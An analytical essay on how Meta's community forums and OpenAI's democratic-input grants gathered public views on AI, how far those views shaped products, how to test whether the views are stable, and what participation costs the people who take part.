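Meta did not commit before the 2023 forum to any particular response. A reporter from Democracy Technologies, who observed some of the sessions, found that participants were largely enthusiastic but that some didn't understand why Meta was consulting them or what would happen to the results.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, a page updated in March 2026, credits the forum with influencing the company's strategy for what chatbots remember, a more neutral default for AI agents, and features such as notifications that tell users about AI activity. All three are broadly consistent with what participants wanted. But the page doesn't include the date of any decision or what Meta would have done without the forum. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that users could delete or switch off in early 2024, so Meta might have added similar controls anyway.

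Meta also reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it. The proposal participants supported also let users delete those conversations, which Meta's summary leaves out.

Meta (2025) later announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise the content and adverts they see on its platforms. It promised to notify users several weeks ahead and pointed them to its ad and feed controls. When participants considered the earlier proposal, they wanted notice, but they approved the use of past conversations to give better answers, not to choose adverts.

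Meta's clearest claim of influence concerns its 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse, which it says "played a direct role" in the addition of mute assist, a speech detection tool for people who create virtual worlds. For the 2024 forum and the 2025 forum on AI agents, its pages list findings but no product changes. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* led readers to expect more. It promised that Meta would disclose more about how it acted on results, and that the lab would hold calls to tell past participants about Meta's response. Meta says putting the results into practice can take time.

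A forum on wearable devices such as AI glasses may be a harder test of participants' influence. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports that American participants wanted individuals to decide how people use these devices in public, while Indian participants slightly preferred the government to decide. Meta says that its product teams "receive briefings" on the results, but it can't meet the Indian participants' preference by adding a setting. It would be much stronger evidence of influence if Meta supported a government rule that restricted its own products.

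Meta has shown that a company can commit in advance to following other people's decisions. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta set up an Oversight Board to rule on whether it should remove particular posts, and pledged to follow the rulings unless doing so would break the law. Meta gave this power to lawyers, journalists and other appointed members, not to the public. For a forum, it could start with a smaller commitment, such as publishing a reply within six months to every proposal that wins a majority in each country.

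### Lessons from OpenAI's grants

Even a company that wants to follow public opinion needs to know how long it will last. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found views changed often, even from day to day. The report gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of this was real change and how much was careless answering.

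Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of AI models' behaviour in general. An organiser can measure optimism in a separate survey that also reaches people offline, then weight the forum's responses so that optimists count in proportion to their share of the population. This doesn't help if offline people have concerns that nobody in the forum raises. A team in the Philippines also struggled to transcribe discussions in Tagalog and other local languages because the available software handled them poorly.

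One team's participants wanted to revisit their own decisions. On average, 85 percent supported a clause calling for regular updates to the policy as people learn more and AI changes.

### What a repeat survey would have to show

Before an organiser treats a result as a lasting value, the same people should give much the same answers again. The overall percentage isn't enough, because it can stay the same while individuals change their minds. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people say that an AI assistant should ask permission before it acts, and 600 say so again a month later. If 200 people switched from yes to no and another 200 from no to yes, only 60 percent gave the same answer twice. Random answers in the same proportions would match 52 percent of the time, so kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is:

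(0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17

If only 50 people had switched in each direction, kappa would be 0.79.

A third survey helps separate careless answers from real changes of mind. Suppose people rate the proposal from 0 to 10, then rate it again a week later, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.7. If few people's values change in a week, most of the shortfall from 1 is noise. If ratings six months later still correlate at 0.7 with the first set, people's views have lasted. If the correlation has fallen to 0.35, their underlying views correlate at only about 0.35 / 0.7, or 0.5, with those they held at the start.

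People may also repeat an answer because they remember it, or because nothing has challenged it. The organiser should vary the wording and the cases, and ask again after participants have used the system and heard objections. A value should keep roughly the same priority over competing values each time, even if attitudes change. The organiser should separately check that any difference between two countries reappears in each survey and with each wording.

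Some changes in participants' views are improvements. In one project that Delgado and colleagues describe, people helping to design a system for allocating resources might begin by wanting resources near their own homes. As they compared cases, they began to wonder whether poverty and income should count too. Surveying them again months later could show whether they were still considering those factors.

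### What participation costs participants

Repeated surveys and meetings take up people's time. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta's 2023 forum had two sessions of about three hours each and a 50-page information pack. If each person spent two hours reading the pack, the 1,545 participants gave about 12,000 hours in total, or nearly seven years of full-time work.

Sloane and colleagues argue that developers should recognise participation as work, which means asking for consent, letting people opt out and offering to pay them. They include the work of people who improve AI without joining a forum, for example by identifying objects in pictures to prove to a website that they are human. Meta offers participants in its forums technology, an internet connection and childcare if they need them. Payment should also cover lost wages and should never depend on what people say. Paid participants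 still need an answer to their proposals, because payment doesn't replace influence.

The burden is heavier for communities that several organisations want to hear from. Suresh and colleagues cite a warning that asking marginalised people to imagine new technology can frustrate them, and recommend starting from the harms they already face. A debt adviser might send the same rejected borrowers to a university, a regulator and a lender within a year. If nothing changes, those who are disappointed will probably stop coming. Suppose 50 of 100 borrowers still trust the process. If 40 of them return but only 20 of the others do, two-thirds of the people at the next meeting will trust the process, and the lender may mistake this for growing approval.

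An organiser should first read what earlier consultations found and ask the community what came of them. If every decision has already been made, the organiser should cancel the meeting. Birhane and colleagues count refusal as a form of participation, so the organiser should also report who declined to take part and why, instead of quietly replacing them with more willing people.
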